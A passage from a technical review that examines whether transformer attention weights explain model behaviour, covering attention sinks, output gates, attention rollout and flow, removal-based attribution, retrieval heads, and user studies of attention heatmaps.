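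BERT also seems to reduce the contribution of common words through the length of their vectors. Rarer words had longer vectors, with a rank correlation of 0.75 between a word's frequency rank and its vector length. The correlation between frequency rank and attention weight was only 0.06, so a heatmap of BERT's weights would miss most of the difference in how the model treats "the" and an informative noun.

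Translation allows a comparison with human judgment, because people have marked which German words correspond to which English ones. Kobayashi and colleagues extracted word alignments from a German-to-English transformer, once using attention weights and once using vector lengths, and compared them with the human alignments. In the best layer, the error rate was 29.8% with weights and 25.0% with lengths. A standard alignment program had an error rate of 28.4%, and a better one had 21.0%.

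Those figures depend on matching the weights to the right word. In early layers, the heads put weight on the source of the English word the decoder had just received, and in later layers on the source of the word it was about to produce. When Kobayashi and colleagues matched the weights to the upcoming word, as translation heatmaps normally do, the best layer had an error rate of 47.7% with weights and 41.4% with lengths. A reader could easily mistake a correct alignment for a wrong one because the heatmap is off by one word.

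Length is also an imperfect measure of contribution because it ignores direction. Suppose that three positions contribute the vectors (5, 0), (−5, 0) and (0, 1). Ranking by length puts the first two far above the third, but they cancel each other and the output is (0, 1). For a classifier like the one in the film example, the signed contribution αᵢ(θ · hᵢ) avoids this problem because it projects each vector onto the one direction that the classifier uses. A head in the middle of a transformer has no such single direction.

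### Attention sinks

In large language models, weight and contribution differ most at the beginning of the text. The first token is usually a marker with no meaning of its own, yet it receives a large share of all attention. Researchers call such a token an attention sink. In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) counted the heads in Meta's Llama 3.1 models that gave the first token more than 0.8 of their weight on average.

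| Model | Layers | Attention heads | Heads with over 0.8 on the first token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 32 | 1,024 | 46% |
| 70 billion parameters | 80 | 5,120 | 73% |
| 405 billion parameters | 126 | 16,128 | 78% |

They also examined one head in the first layer of Gemma 7B, a Google model. If the previous token is an apostrophe, the head puts nearly all its weight there. Otherwise, it attends to the start marker. The apostrophe has the longest value vector and the start marker has the shortest, so the head changes the text's representation a lot when the previous token is an apostrophe and hardly at all when it isn't.

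People who draw heatmaps often delete the first token and rescale the remaining weights, which can make a head that contributes little look important. If a head gives 0.95 to the start marker and 0.04 to "dreadful", the rescaled heatmap shows "dreadful" with 80% of the weight. In the head's actual output, "dreadful" has a weight of only 0.04, and most of the weight goes to the start marker, whose vector is very short.

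Barbero and colleagues think sinks are useful because they slow down mixing. Each attention layer blends the vectors at different positions, and after many layers the vectors could become too similar to tell apart. A head that attends to the sink leaves them nearly unchanged. If this explanation is right, longer texts and larger models should need stronger sinks. The Llama figures fit this prediction, as do experiments in which the researchers trained small models on the same amount of text cut into pieces of different lengths. Models trained on pieces of 128 tokens developed almost no sinks, and those trained on longer pieces developed strong ones.

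In another experiment, they changed one word of a prompt to Gemma 7B, for example "greatest" to "best", and tracked the effect through the layers. The effect spread much further when they removed the start marker. But removing the marker can damage a model in other ways, so this result is weaker support than it seems. In one of their small models, which was trained with the marker always in first place, removing it raised the loss from 2.69 to 7.56.

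Because of that jump, leave-one-out importance, which is measured by removal, would rank the start marker above almost every word, although the marker carries no information about the text. The marker matters because, like "truly" in the film example, it holds weight that would otherwise go to other positions.

Rizwan, Salam and Uddin (2026), in *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*, describe a dispute over whether sinks absorb unused attention or store information that the model retrieves later. If sinks do store information in some models, a weight on the first token could matter there after all. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) adds that a sink can affect other positions even when it stores nothing. When many positions attend to the same token, they all receive some of the same vector, which gives their representations a common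 direction.

### Gates on a head's output

If heads use the sink because softmax forces them to spend their weight somewhere, then a head with another way to stay silent shouldn't need one. *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* tests this with models of up to 15 billion parameters. The model computes a gate from the current position's vector x and multiplies it into the head's output y, component by component:

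y′ = y ⊙ σ(xW)

Without gates, the largest model gave an average of 46.7% of its attention to the first token, and 83% in one layer. With a separate gate for each head, the average fell to 4.8% and that layer's share to 4%. The gated model also predicted text slightly better and ran less than 2% slower.

How much a gate reduces attention to the first token depends on its design. Rizwan and colleagues note that when all heads shared one gate, the first token still drew 30.1% of the attention. They also tried separate gates in their own models of about a million parameters and did not reproduce the reduction, but this may only mean that models this small behave differently. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* agrees with the original result, reporting that attention to the first token built up much less during training in models with gates than in models without them.

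A heatmap from a gated model is easier to read because the start marker no longer dominates it, but it still doesn't show the gate. If a head's gate is at 0.02, the heatmap may highlight "dreadful" even though only a fiftieth of the head's output is passed on.

Some newer models use much less softmax attention. Rizwan and colleagues describe Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, in which 69 of 93 layers replace softmax attention with a fixed-size memory that the model updates token by token. Only the other 24 layers, which have output gates, produce the attention weights that people plot. Kimi K3 also uses attention to choose among the outputs of earlier layers, so some of its attention weights apply to layers rather than words.

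### Tracing weights through several layers

By layer 20 of a transformer, 19 earlier layers have already mixed information from other positions into the vector that a head reads. For this reason, Abdelhalim, Edinger and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Explain't*, gave up on using attention to study how models relate words such as "Labradoodle" and "dog". They found that by the middle layers, the vector at a position pointed in a very different direction from the embedding of its word. They also found that attention maps still looked linguistically sensible after they had shuffled the embeddings or added noise to the scores. The change in direction isn't decisive, since a model could keep all the information about a word but encode it differently. The finding about the maps is more worrying for anyone who trusts a map because it looks right.

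One response is to trace the weights back to the input. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed two methods, attention rollout and attention flow. Rollout treats attention as a fixed quantity that divides at every layer according to the weights. Because a residual connection also carries each position's old vector forward, rollout assumes that half of each new vector comes from the attention weights and half from the position itself. With A⁽ˡ⁾ for the matrix of weights in layer l, averaged over heads, and I for the identity matrix, the shares after layer l are

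R⁽ˡ⁾ = (½A⁽ˡ⁾ + ½I) R⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾

Suppose a small model processes "film truly dreadful" through one single-head transformer layer, then gives its classifier a weighted sum of the three positions. The middle columns of this table show where each position gets its information in the transformer layer, and the last column shows its weight in the final sum. The numbers are again invented.

| Position | From "film" | From "truly" | From "dreadful" | Weight in the final sum |
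|---|---|---|---|---|
| film | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| truly | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| dreadful | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.3 |

A heatmap of the final weights would highlight "truly", although the position of "truly" has taken most of its information from "dreadful". To compute the share of "dreadful", rollout first averages the transformer layer's weights with the identity matrix. By this measure, the three positions take 0.05, 0.4 and 0.9 of their content from "dreadful". Multiplying these values by the final weights and adding the results gives "dreadful" a share of 0.1 × 0.05 + 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.515.

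Flow treats the same network as a set of pipes, with each weight as the capacity of a pipe, and computes the most that could run between the output and one input word. A path can carry no more than its narrowest pipe allows. For "dreadful", the three paths carry 0.05, 0.4 and 0.3, for a total of 0.75. Flow treats each word separately, so the results don't sum to one. The next table also includes the method Wu and colleagues used for their sentiment study. It multiplies the weights as rollout does but leaves out the residual connections.

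| Word | Final weight | Wu and colleagues' tracing | Rollout | Flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| film | 0.1 | 0.17 | 0.135 | 0.20 |
| truly | 0.6 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.65 |
| dreadful | 0.3 | 0.73 | 0.515 | 0.75 |

All three methods rank "dreadful" first, but the final weights alone do not. The methods disagree about "truly", whose share in the second column is less than a third of its share by rollout. Rollout's half-and-half split is a convention. In a real model, the balance depends on the lengths of the vectors involved, which none of the three methods uses.

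Abnar and Zuidema found that rollout and flow matched gradients and the effect of blanking out words more closely than raw weights did. Bibal and colleagues report a 2021 proof that attention flows are Shapley values and that ordinary attention weights are not. Shapley values are a standard way to divide a total fairly among those who produced it. In that proof, the total is the amount of flow through the network of weights, not the model's prediction, so a sink would receive a large share of it.

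Barbero and colleagues proved an upper limit on how strongly a small change in one input token can affect the final vector at another position, treating the attention weights as fixed. The limit is a constant times a sum over all paths through the layers, where each path contributes the product of the weights along it. Rollout computes the same sum, except in how it treats heads and residual connections. A word with very little traced attention can therefore have only a small influence, relative to the others, through the vectors that attention passes on, but a word with a lot of traced attention may have a large influence or almost none.

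### Different weights with the same output

Tracing assumes that the weights in each layer have a definite meaning. Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, showed that on long texts they often don't, because many sets of weights give exactly the same output from a head. The argument is like Wiegreffe and Pinter's count for film reviews, except that a head's output has d components instead of one. If a text has n tokens and n is greater than d + 1, the weights can change in at least n − d − 1 independent directions without changing the head's output.

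BERT's heads use vectors with 64 components, so a passage of 128 tokens has at least 63 such directions. The models in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* have heads with 128 components and were trained on texts of 4,096 tokens, so a text of that length has at least 3,967 such directions.

Brunner and colleagues suggested removing the part of the weights that has no effect. They called the remainder effective attention. It describes what a head does more reliably, but it can contain negative numbers and can no longer be read as a set of percentages. Kobayashi and colleagues objected that this method only separates weights that cancel out from those that don't, and ignores how much the remaining weights contribute. The correction also does nothing on short texts. Wu and colleagues noted that their own models were outside the range where the problem arises.

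Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection to detached weights applies here too, since the model's queries and keys might never produce the alternatives. *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (Wen, Li and colleagues, 2023) addresses this by studying whole models that solve the same task. The models read strings of nested brackets such as "( [ ] )" and predict which closing brackets may come next. The natural solution is for a head to attend to the most recent bracket that is still open, and many people would expect a heatmap to show this.

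They proved that a model can solve the task without any such pattern, as long as each matched pair of brackets has no net effect on the output. There are many ways to arrange that. For example, a head can spread its weight evenly over the whole string if the vectors for an opening bracket and its closing partner cancel each other. Only the brackets that are still open then remain in the sum, and the next layer can find the innermost one if each vector also encodes how deeply its bracket is nested. A single layer's attention pattern can even be close to random while the model as a whole works correctly.

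Wen and colleagues also trained models on the task and found that ordinary training led to very different attention patterns, most of which did not resemble the natural solution. Each heatmap accurately shows its model's weights, but someone who saw even attention over the whole string would probably conclude, wrongly, that the model had failed to learn about nesting. Avoiding that mistake requires examining the value vectors and the later layers together with the weights.

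### Information in the pattern of weights

Besides controlling how much of each vector gets through, the weights can carry information themselves. Bibal and colleagues describe a 2021 study by Bai and colleagues, who call this effect a "combinatorial shortcut". If someone adds the same meaningless tokens, such as A, B and C, to every document in a collection, those tokens carry no information about any particular document. A trained model may still give some of them high weights, because it has learned a vector for A that resembles the vector for "good".

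Suppose that training gives A evidence of +4 and B evidence of −4. The scoring function has access to the rest of the text through the encoder. When a review is favourable, it gives 0.9 of the weight to A and 0.1 to B, so the total evidence is 3.2. When the review is unfavourable, it reverses the weights and the total is −3.2. The classifier gets the right answer from two tokens that are the same in every review, because the split of weight between them carries information from the rest of the text.

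Training would have strongly encouraged something similar in the entailment models that received the hypothesis only through the attention weights. RETAIN shows a milder form of this effect, as adding medications to a patient's record changed the contributions of heart codes already in it.

None of the corrections above would solve this problem. A has a large weight, a long vector and a real contribution of 3.6, so a measure based on contributions would rank it first. The measure would miss the words that made the review favourable, because they affected the output only by setting the weights. Finding them requires a method that traces the computation back through the scoring function, or an experiment that changes the words themselves.

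## Do attention weights predict the effect of interventions in large language models?

A direct way to find out which parts of a text a model used is to remove each part and measure the effect, but for a long document this requires many runs of a large language model. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026) investigates how few runs are enough to approximate all these effects. If attention weights predicted the effects, they could make most of the runs unnecessary, and they would be useful even if a heatmap of them is not an explanation by itself.

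### One coefficient per attention head

In *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) trained a method called Attribution with Attention to predict the effects of interventions from attention weights. They define a part of the input, or source, as influencing a response if removing it would make the model much less likely to generate that response. A source can be a single token, a sentence or a whole passage.

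Researchers had often averaged the attention weights of all heads. Cohen-Wang and other colleagues had found in an earlier study that this worked well for some language models and badly for others. This is probably because heads do different things. When Phi-3.5-mini, a small Microsoft model, wrote that a footballer had kicked field goals of 27, 21 and 25 yards, one head in layer 19 attended to those numbers in the source text, while other heads attended to words that seemed unrelated.

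The method therefore treats each head as a separate predictor. It adds up the weight a head gives to a source's tokens and averages the total over the tokens of the response. With aₕ(s) for the result at head h, the score of source s is

τ(s) = Σₕ θₕ aₕ(s)

The method learns only the coefficients θₕ, one for each head, and uses the same values for every text. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 of them. If they are all equal and positive, the scores rank the sources in the same order as plain averaging.

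In an invented example, a model has only two heads and reads three passages. The coefficients are 10 for head 1 and 0.5 for head 2.

| Passage | Weight, head 1 | Weight, head 2 | Average weight | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.02 | 0.60 | 0.31 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 3.05 |
| C | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.85 |

A ranks first by the average because head 2 gives it so much weight, but last by the score. A coefficient reflects how much a head's output usually affects the response, which a heatmap doesn't show. However, the coefficient can't correct for differences within a head, such as a position with an unusually short value vector.

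To learn the coefficients, Cohen-Wang and colleagues took 2,000 examples and removed random tokens from each one 32 times, with every token having a 50% chance of removal. They removed tokens by masking them in all heads and layers, so no other position could attend to them, and recorded the probability p of a sentence from the original response. They then used gradient descent to maximize the correlation between the total score of the remaining tokens and ln(p / (1 − p)), which rises with p but has no upper or lower limit. This takes about 64,000 runs of the model, but it is done only once, and scoring a new text requires no removals.

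### How well the scores predict removals

Cohen-Wang and colleagues used two measures of accuracy. The first is the drop in log-probability when they removed the k sources with the highest scores:

drop = ln p(Y | X) − ln p(Y | X without the top k sources)

X is the input, Y is the generated sentence, and k is 5. If the probability of a sentence falls from 0.5 to 0.05, its log-probability drops by ln 10, or about 2.3. A large drop means the method has found sources the sentence depended on.

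The second measure tests all the scores, not just the highest. The researchers removed random sets of sources and predicted the effect of each removal by adding up the scores of the remaining sources. They then computed the rank correlation between these predictions and the actual probabilities. In the example above, the remaining scores add up to 3.90 without A, 1.35 without B and 3.55 without C, so the sentence is predicted to be least likely without B.

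The experiments tested Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini on summaries of news articles and on questions about Wikipedia articles and web pages, with 400 examples from each of four datasets. A third model, DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-7B, was trained to imitate the reasoning of the larger DeepSeek-R1. It writes out its reasoning before it answers, so its sources included that reasoning.

Attribution with Attention consistently outperformed both plain averaging and gradients. It did about as well as a method that needs much more computation, which fits a new set of scores to each text from between 32 and 256 removals. Averaging did very badly on Phi-3.5-mini. The large learned coefficients for that model are mostly in the middle layers, while those for the other two models are spread more evenly, so averaging over all layers may obscure Phi-3.5-mini's few useful heads.

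In an example from the appendix, the same model was asked whether the magazine *Right On!* or *Castle of Frankenstein* ended first. It answered *Right On!*, although it gave 2011 as the end date for *Right On!* and 1975 for *Castle of Frankenstein*. For one statement in this answer, the learned scores highlighted only the opening of the passage on *Right On!*, while averaging highlighted fragments about other publications, including a mention of the National Geographic Society. Good attributions can show which text a wrong answer drew on without showing that the answer is wrong.

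Coefficients learned from a general collection of instructions worked about as well as those learned from the task itself, and coefficients trained on single tokens also worked for sentences. The coefficients therefore seem to describe the heads and not just one dataset.

Once trained, the method took less than half as long as one model run, even when it had to recompute the attention weights, which some fast attention software never stores. By a rough count, the runs it saves make up for the 64,000 training runs after 2,000 texts if the alternative is 32 removals per text, and after 250 texts if it is 256.

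Cohen-Wang and colleagues also used the scores to shorten the input. In HotpotQA, a set of questions whose answers combine two passages, most of the passages supplied are irrelevant. They kept only the highest-scoring passages and had the model answer again. Across 4,000 questions, this improved the answers more than selecting passages by plain averaging or by the method with 32 removals per text.

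This is good evidence that attention weights contain information about cause and effect in large language models. However, it supports using a combination of heads calibrated against removal experiments, not the plain heatmap most people would look at. *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025) includes a simpler way to choose heads, using only the last-layer head with the most influence on the answer.

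The scores also simply add up, so no choice of coefficients can make them capture interactions between passages. If two passages both contain the answer, removing both may change the output a lot even if removing either one changes little. Cohen-Wang and colleagues also point out that attention contributes to the probability of every candidate word, not only the one the model writes. If "cat" has a probability of 50% and "dog" 40%, the model probably attends to evidence for both.

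### Raising the weights directly

Dangal and Shakya changed the attention weights instead of the text. They raised the attention on articles, prepositions and punctuation marks by adding the same constant to those tokens' scores in every head and layer, and found no consistent benefit. The models had between 124 million and 3.2 billion parameters, and none had been trained to follow instructions.

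Neither GPT-2 nor the smaller of two Llama models improved significantly. OPT-1.3B, an older model from Meta, improved by an average of 1.6 percentage points for words 10 to 30 tokens back and worsened by 0.3 points for words 40 to 90 tokens back. The larger Llama model worsened by up to five points, but this result is based on two runs. The largest drop also came with the smallest constant, 0.1, which looks more like noise than an effect of attention.

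The size of the intervention is uncertain too. The largest constant, 2, multiplies a function word's weight relative to other words by 7.4, so a rise of 16 to 24% is surprisingly small. The starting weight for OPT-1.3B in this check was 0.0113, which is also the average over all words five tokens back. The check may therefore have covered all words and understated the rise for function words.

In another experiment, Dangal and Shakya inserted commas near clause boundaries. At a distance of 80 tokens, this lowered GPT-2's probability for a target word by 0.007, compared with 0.029 when they inserted random content words at random places. They concluded that function words matter for what their hidden states compute, not for how much attention they receive. But random words also garble a text more than commas do, which may explain the larger drop. The conclusion is also too strong, because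 a transformer moves information between positions only through attention. Whatever the model computes at a comma can affect a later word only if some head gives the comma weight.

They also tested retrieval, using four facts about made-up names, with filler text between the facts. The table shows how often the model ranked the right name above the other three, which would happen about 25% of the time by chance. The last column shows how much the average attention weight falls between 5 and 80 tokens back.

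| Model | Right name first, 10 tokens back | Right name first, 80 tokens back | Fall in attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 35.5% | 58.5% | 89.7% |
| OPT-1.3B | 36.0% | 84.0% | 81.7% |

Dangal and Shakya took the difference between the models as evidence that the decline in attention does not predict retrieval. But the model whose attention declined less did better at 80 tokens, as one would expect from the weights. Comparing distances within each model gives their conclusion stronger support, since both models did better at the longer distance, where the average weight is lower. This evidence is still uncertain, because the longer distance also put more space between the competing facts.

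### Why both results can be right

Removing a passage and raising its weight are different interventions, and the second is usually much smaller. Suppose that a head gives a share p of its weight to a group of tokens. Let f be the weighted average of the value vectors in the group and g the weighted average of all the others. The head's output is pf + (1 − p)g. Removing the group leaves g, while raising its share to p′ gives p′f + (1 − p′)g, so the changes in the output are

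removing the group: p(g − f)

raising its share: (p′ − p)(f − g)

Raising a token's share of attention by 20% changes it a fifth as much as reducing it to zero would, and in the opposite direction. Reducing the share to zero can therefore damage the model's output even though the 20% increase may have no noticeable effect.

Training also makes small shifts in attention less likely to help. A model's parameters can produce a general preference for function words, so if strengthening that preference improved predictions, training would probably have done so already. After successful training, small changes of this kind should make little difference to average performance, even if the model depends heavily on its attention weights. Removing a passage, by contrast, takes away information that the remaining words may not be able to replace.

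The coefficients in Attribution with Attention differ between heads, whereas Dangal and Shakya applied the same constant to all of them. The effects on the other heads could have hidden any benefit in a few useful ones. Their result is therefore a reason not to assume that increasing average attention improves a model, but it provides little evidence about whether selected heads can predict the effect of a removal.

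A better way to test the link would be to raise the weight on one passage, only in the heads with the largest coefficients, and check whether the response changes as predicted. *DySCO* (2026) comes closer to this test by using selected heads to adjust attention while a model generates text.

### How removal tests can mislead

All these comparisons depend on how researchers remove words and score the results. In *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, Huang and Chan (2026) found a serious bias in two existing measures. Both use a word's importance score, between 0 and 1, as a probability. To measure sufficiency, researchers keep each word with that probability, blank out the others, and record how much of the original prediction remains. To measure comprehensiveness, they remove each word with that probability and record how much the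 prediction changes.

A method that gives every word a high score keeps more words when sufficiency is measured and removes more when comprehensiveness is measured. On IMDB reviews, random scores kept about 80 words on average and got 0.132 for sufficiency, while attention weights kept 17 and got 0.052. Only one method did better than random, and it also kept far more words than most.

Huang and Chan corrected this by raising all of a method's scores to a power a, chosen so that each method keeps the same share π of the m words on average:

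(1/m) Σᵢ sᵢᵃ = π

Scores of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, for example, keep half of the words on average, but raising the scores to the power 3.7 reduces this to a quarter. The researchers repeated the test for values of π from 0.05 to 0.95 and combined the results. They also ran an older deletion test, removing the highest-scoring words in steps of 5% and recording how often the classification changed.

The table shows averages over three classification tasks for deletion and over five tasks for the other two measures. Higher scores are better on all three measures. "Attention" means the raw weights in the last layer, and Value Zeroing measures importance by blanking out one token's representation at a time. Grad-ELLM is Huang and Chan's own method, which combines gradients with attention.

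| Method | Deletion, Llama 8B | Deletion, Mistral 7B | Sufficiency, Llama 70B | Comprehensiveness, Llama 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.276 | 0.302 | 0.619 | 0.416 |
| Plain gradient | 0.246 | 0.259 | 0.603 | 0.385 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.245 | 0.252 | 0.601 | 0.366 |
| Value Zeroing | 0.286 | 0.283 | 0.593 | 0.378 |
| Grad-ELLM | 0.269 | 0.271 | 0.593 | 0.420 |
| Random scores | 0.231 | 0.238 | 0.510 | 0.377 |

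Raw attention beat random scores in every column and led in two of them. Few people would have expected this after the experiments of 2019. It was also fast, taking about 0.3 seconds per review on the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, compared with 45 seconds for Value Zeroing. These figures suggest that gradients are not always the better choice for a language model.

However, these results do not vindicate attention. Random scores reached more than four fifths of attention's sufficiency score, so much of each score depends on how many words remain rather than which ones. On the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models, attention's average comprehensiveness score was almost the same as the random one. BoolQ, a dataset of yes-or-no questions, distorts that average in one of the two models, with scores up to 2.4 when most others are below 0.8. Without BoolQ, attention would average 0.57 against 0.50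 for random scores, and would also be slightly ahead of Grad-ELLM. Grad-ELLM also had an advantage, because Huang and Chan chose how many layers it used based on its results on each dataset.

The outcome also depends on whether the model can redistribute its attention after a word is removed. Removing a word can matter because its weight moves to other words, as the "film truly dreadful" example showed. Huang and Chan repeated their tests with the attention weights frozen at their values for the full text, which excludes this effect. Plain gradients then scored slightly higher than raw attention for sufficiency in both smaller models.

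Neither version solves the problem of unfamiliar inputs. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* defines faithfulness using only interventions that the model's training has prepared it for. Dangal and Shakya's added constants don't meet this condition, so any harm they did might come from altering the model in an unfamiliar way and not from the role of function words. Texts with half their tokens masked probably don't meet it either, which makes the success of Attribution with Attention harder to interpret, because its coefficients could partly predict how a model responds to damaged text.

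The definition also limits how far a prediction can be from the size of the actual effect, which makes it a stricter standard than a rank correlation. A rank correlation can be perfect even when every prediction is ten times too large. The correct order is enough for choosing which passages to show a reader, but telling an auditor how much an answer depended on a document requires accurate sizes too.

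The developers of Steerling-8B, the model described in the same paper, tried to meet the condition through training. Steerling-8B generates text by filling in masked positions, so it was trained on texts with missing words throughout. In its version of leave-one-out, a word's importance is how much the output token's score falls when the mask replaces that word.

The model came within about 10% of the average benchmark results of comparable open models, which used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. This makes removal a fairer experiment, but it needs an extra run for every word and doesn't help with existing models.

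### Removing the heads that retrieve

Researchers can also remove attention heads without changing the text. The most useful experiments here concern retrieval heads, because researchers identify these heads by their attention weights. A 2024 paper by Wenhao Wu and colleagues introduced the term. *DySCO* describes a retrieval head as one that puts a high weight on an earlier occurrence of the token the model is generating, as if copying it from the text. Fewer than 5% of heads do this.

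If the attention pattern of retrieval heads reflects what they do, masking them should stop a model from finding facts in a long text. *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (2026) reports a test of this. The researchers masked either the retrieval heads or the same number of other heads chosen at random, and the models had to recall a fact hidden in irrelevant text.

| Model | Heads masked | Recall, all heads | Recall, retrieval heads masked | Recall, random heads masked |
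|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 | 87 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Qwen2.5 | 58 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 1.00 |

The large contrast with the random heads shows that an attention pattern can identify parts of a model that a task depends on. But the selection can miss some of these parts, since Qwen2.5 still found more than half of the facts without the selected heads.

Similar results hold for longer texts and for images. *Can Retrieval Heads See Images?* (2026) identified attention heads in the vision-language model Qwen3-VL-8B on inputs of about 8,000 tokens, then masked them on inputs of more than 100,000. Accuracy fell to 9.1% for finding text and to zero for finding images.

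Random heads are a weak control if the retrieval heads are mostly in particular layers, because removing any heads from those layers might do more harm than removing heads elsewhere. *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026) addresses this by comparing retrieval heads with other heads from the same layers. It also uses separate texts to select the heads and to test them. Removing the retrieval heads still harmed the model's next step in a reasoning task more than removing the other heads did.

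In these heads, attention weight probably correlates with contribution, because a head that copies has to pass on the token it attends to. Their heatmaps are therefore more trustworthy than most. But these heads are at most 5% of the total, so an average over all heads consists mostly of others, including those that put most of their weight on an attention sink.

Researchers can also use retrieval heads to improve a model. *From Interpretability to Performance* (2026) describes a way to train a model to prefer its own responses to those of a copy with its retrieval heads masked. This improved performance on long texts in four models from three families, though part of the gain might come from preference training in general.

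Removing heads can also give misleading results. Besides redundant heads, Kadem and Zheng describe backup heads that become active only when another head is removed, which makes the removed head look unimportant. One head can also serve several purposes, so removing it may disturb unrelated abilities.

Activation patching keeps the rest of the model closer to its usual state than setting a head's output to zero does, because it replaces the output with the same head's output on a similar text. Nguyen, Dang and Inoue (2026), in *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models*, used it on logic puzzles that a model solves step by step. They paired each puzzle with a version in which one fact or rule was different, so that another step became correct. They then copied the outputs of selected heads from the original run into the altered one. With D for the model's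 score for the original step minus its score for the alternative, the share of the original behaviour that the heads restore is

(D_patched − D_altered) / (D_original − D_altered)

If D is 4 in the original run, −2 in the altered run and 3 after patching, then patching the heads restores 5/6 of the difference. For each kind of decision, patching about 3% of heads restored most of the model's behaviour, and the reverse experiment largely removed it. When the researchers disabled these heads, the models still wrote reasoning in the right format but could no longer reason correctly. Disabling the same number of randomly chosen heads had little effect.

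The work of reading the facts and rules was spread over more heads, in earlier layers. The information at the positions the deciding heads attend to may therefore have come through many other heads, which a heatmap of the deciding heads would not show. Nguyen and colleagues selected heads by the effects of patching, not by attention weights, so their results show that a few heads can be decisive but not that the weights would have identified them.

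Patching every head takes many runs. *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation* (2026) presents a method that needs less computation because it uses gradients to approximate the effect of changing a head. The paper applies it to 50 ways in which a translation can depend on context, in four models with up to 9 billion parameters. Like other gradient methods, this one estimates the effect of a large change from that of a small one, so important findings still need a direct check.

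### Why a head attends where it does

An attention weight shows where a head attends, and an intervention can show whether this matters, but neither explains why the head attends there. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) presents a method for explaining this. The method describes a model's vectors as sums of features, which are directions that often correspond to something a person can recognise, such as large size. It then breaks down the attention score between two positions into interactions between the features at one position and those at the other.

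The breakdown is possible because the score is a dot product. Let the vector at the attending position be a sum of features f with strengths a_f, and the vector at the other position a sum of features g with strengths b_g. Leaving aside normalisation and the encoding of word order, the score is

s = (1/√d) Σ_f Σ_g a_f b_g (W_Q f · W_K g)

W_Q and W_K are the matrices that produce queries and keys, and d is the number of components in a key. Each term is the part of the score that comes from one pair of features. A large positive term means the head attends to positions with feature g when the current position has feature f.

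Kamath and colleagues added this information to attribution graphs, which are diagrams of how features influence each other and the model's output. Earlier graphs treated attention weights as given, so they could show what a head had moved from one position to another but not why it had attended there. The same approach could in principle expose a model that encodes its answer in how it divides weight between two meaningless tokens, because the words that set the weights would appear in the explanation.

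*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) traces one such computation to the output, in a model given extra training to make its attention sparse. The model must produce the opposite of "large". Features for "large" and "opposite" at one position cause a few heads to attend to it from a later position. These heads move the information to the later position, and their value and output matrices turn the representation of "large" into that of "small". A heatmap would show only that the later position attended to the earlier one.

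These explanations can be very long. If each position has 50 active features, a single score is the sum of 2,500 terms, and positive and negative terms may cancel. The features usually come from a separate network that researchers train to break up the model's vectors, and its errors carry over into the explanation. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) describes a way to find the relevant features without training such a network.

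*Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) notes that the features that determine a head's attention score are not necessarily the ones that matter most in its output. This is a version of the older gap between weight and contribution. For example, a head might attend to a word because it is a noun, but pass on the information that the word is negative. The attention weight alone doesn't show either feature, and a full account of the head's effect needs both.

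## Do attention highlights help people reach correct answers faster?

People who see a heatmap might trust the model more, agree with its highlights, get better at predicting what the model will do, or make faster and more accurate decisions of their own. One of these outcomes can improve while another gets worse, though researchers often treat them as interchangeable. Many studies of "attention" explanations also use highlights from other methods, so their results apply to attention weights only if people respond to all highlights in much the same way.

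### Trust

Akula and Zhu (2022), in *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, asked whether attention explanations raise trust on tasks where the highlights do match other measures of importance. They chose classifying bird photographs because earlier studies had found such a match for images. But their classifier was a convolutional network without attention weights, and the five methods they call "attention based" were saliency methods such as LIME, so the paper's title is broader than what they tested.

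Akula and Zhu randomly assigned 180 people to nine groups. One group saw only the model's predictions, five also saw saliency maps, and three saw other kinds of explanation. The participants then judged which images the model would classify correctly, and Akula and Zhu counted their trust as justified when these judgements were right. By this measure, which is close to predicting the model's behaviour, none of the saliency groups did significantly better than the group that saw only predictions.

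People did better when the explanation named a concept, such as stripes, or showed what would have to change for the model to give a different answer. With about 20 people per group, the study was large enough to detect this benefit but could have missed a small one from saliency maps. On a usefulness scale from 0 to 9, participants rated the saliency maps between 1.5 and 2.1 and the other three methods between 6.1 and 7.4.

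In *User Perception of Attention Visualizations*, Carvallo, Parra and colleagues (2025) tested real attention weights with five medical experts, who each sorted 200 research abstracts by type of study with help from XLNet, a transformer. The highlights showed the weights in the model's last layer, averaged over heads. On a scale from 1 to 5, the experts mostly rated the highlights between 1.6 and 2.6 on average, but rated the model's predicted probability above 4. They preferred shaded backgrounds or darker text to bars under the words, although bars show the weights more precisely.

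The experts reported less mental demand with shaded backgrounds than with plain text (37 against 46 on a standard workload scale), but they also reported slightly more frustration and rated their own performance lower. With five people, these differences could easily be due to chance. The low ratings may also reflect the averaging across attention heads, which mixes useful heads with heads that put most of their weight on separators. Carvallo and colleagues did not report whether the highlights made the experts faster or more accurate.

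### Agreement with human readers

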